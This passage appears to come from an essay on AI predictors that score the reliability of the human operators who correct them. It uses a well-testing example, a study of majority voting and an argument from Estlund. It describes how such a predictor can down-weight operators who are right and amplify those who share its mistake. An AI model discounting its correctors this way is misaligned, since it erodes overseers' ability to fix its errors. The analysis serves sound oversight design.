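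Laboratory tests can break this circle quickly. At the error rates used earlier, the laboratory should agree with the operators on about 1% of the disputed wells if the kit works, but on about 95% if it doesn't. Each time the laboratory tests a randomly chosen disputed well and agrees with the operators, the odds that the kit is faulty are multiplied by about 95. Two such results would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 that the kit works into odds of about 9 to 1 that it's faulty. This works only if the predictor has considered that the kit might be faulty and accepts the laboratory's results.

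Agreement among correctors is a poor substitute for such tests. Kohli tried a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. On the main test, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. It did slightly better than the majority on one of the other tests. When judges make the same mistakes, their agreement can make them seem reliable. Even weights based on the right answers raised accuracy on the main test to only 72.2%, because weighting can't add information that the judges don't have.

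Learned scores can also concentrate power. If three of five operators make the same mistake about the kit as the predictor, it will raise their scores and lower those of the two who read the laboratory reports. Once the three have most of the weight, even a weighted median will preserve the mistake.

The philosopher David Estlund argues that a society shouldn't deny people the vote on grounds of incompetence unless it can establish that incompetence beyond reasonable doubt. Designers could adopt a similar rule and lower an operator's score only after independent checks have shown repeated mistakes. This would protect operators who are right when the predictor is wrong, but it would also let unreliable operators keep their influence for longer.

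Scores based only on independently checked claims avoid most of the circularity. But many subjects have few such claims, and an operator's record on wells is weak evidence of how well they judge a diplomat's intentions. The checks also need trustworthy sources, so designers must choose some measurements to rely on before the predictor can score anyone.
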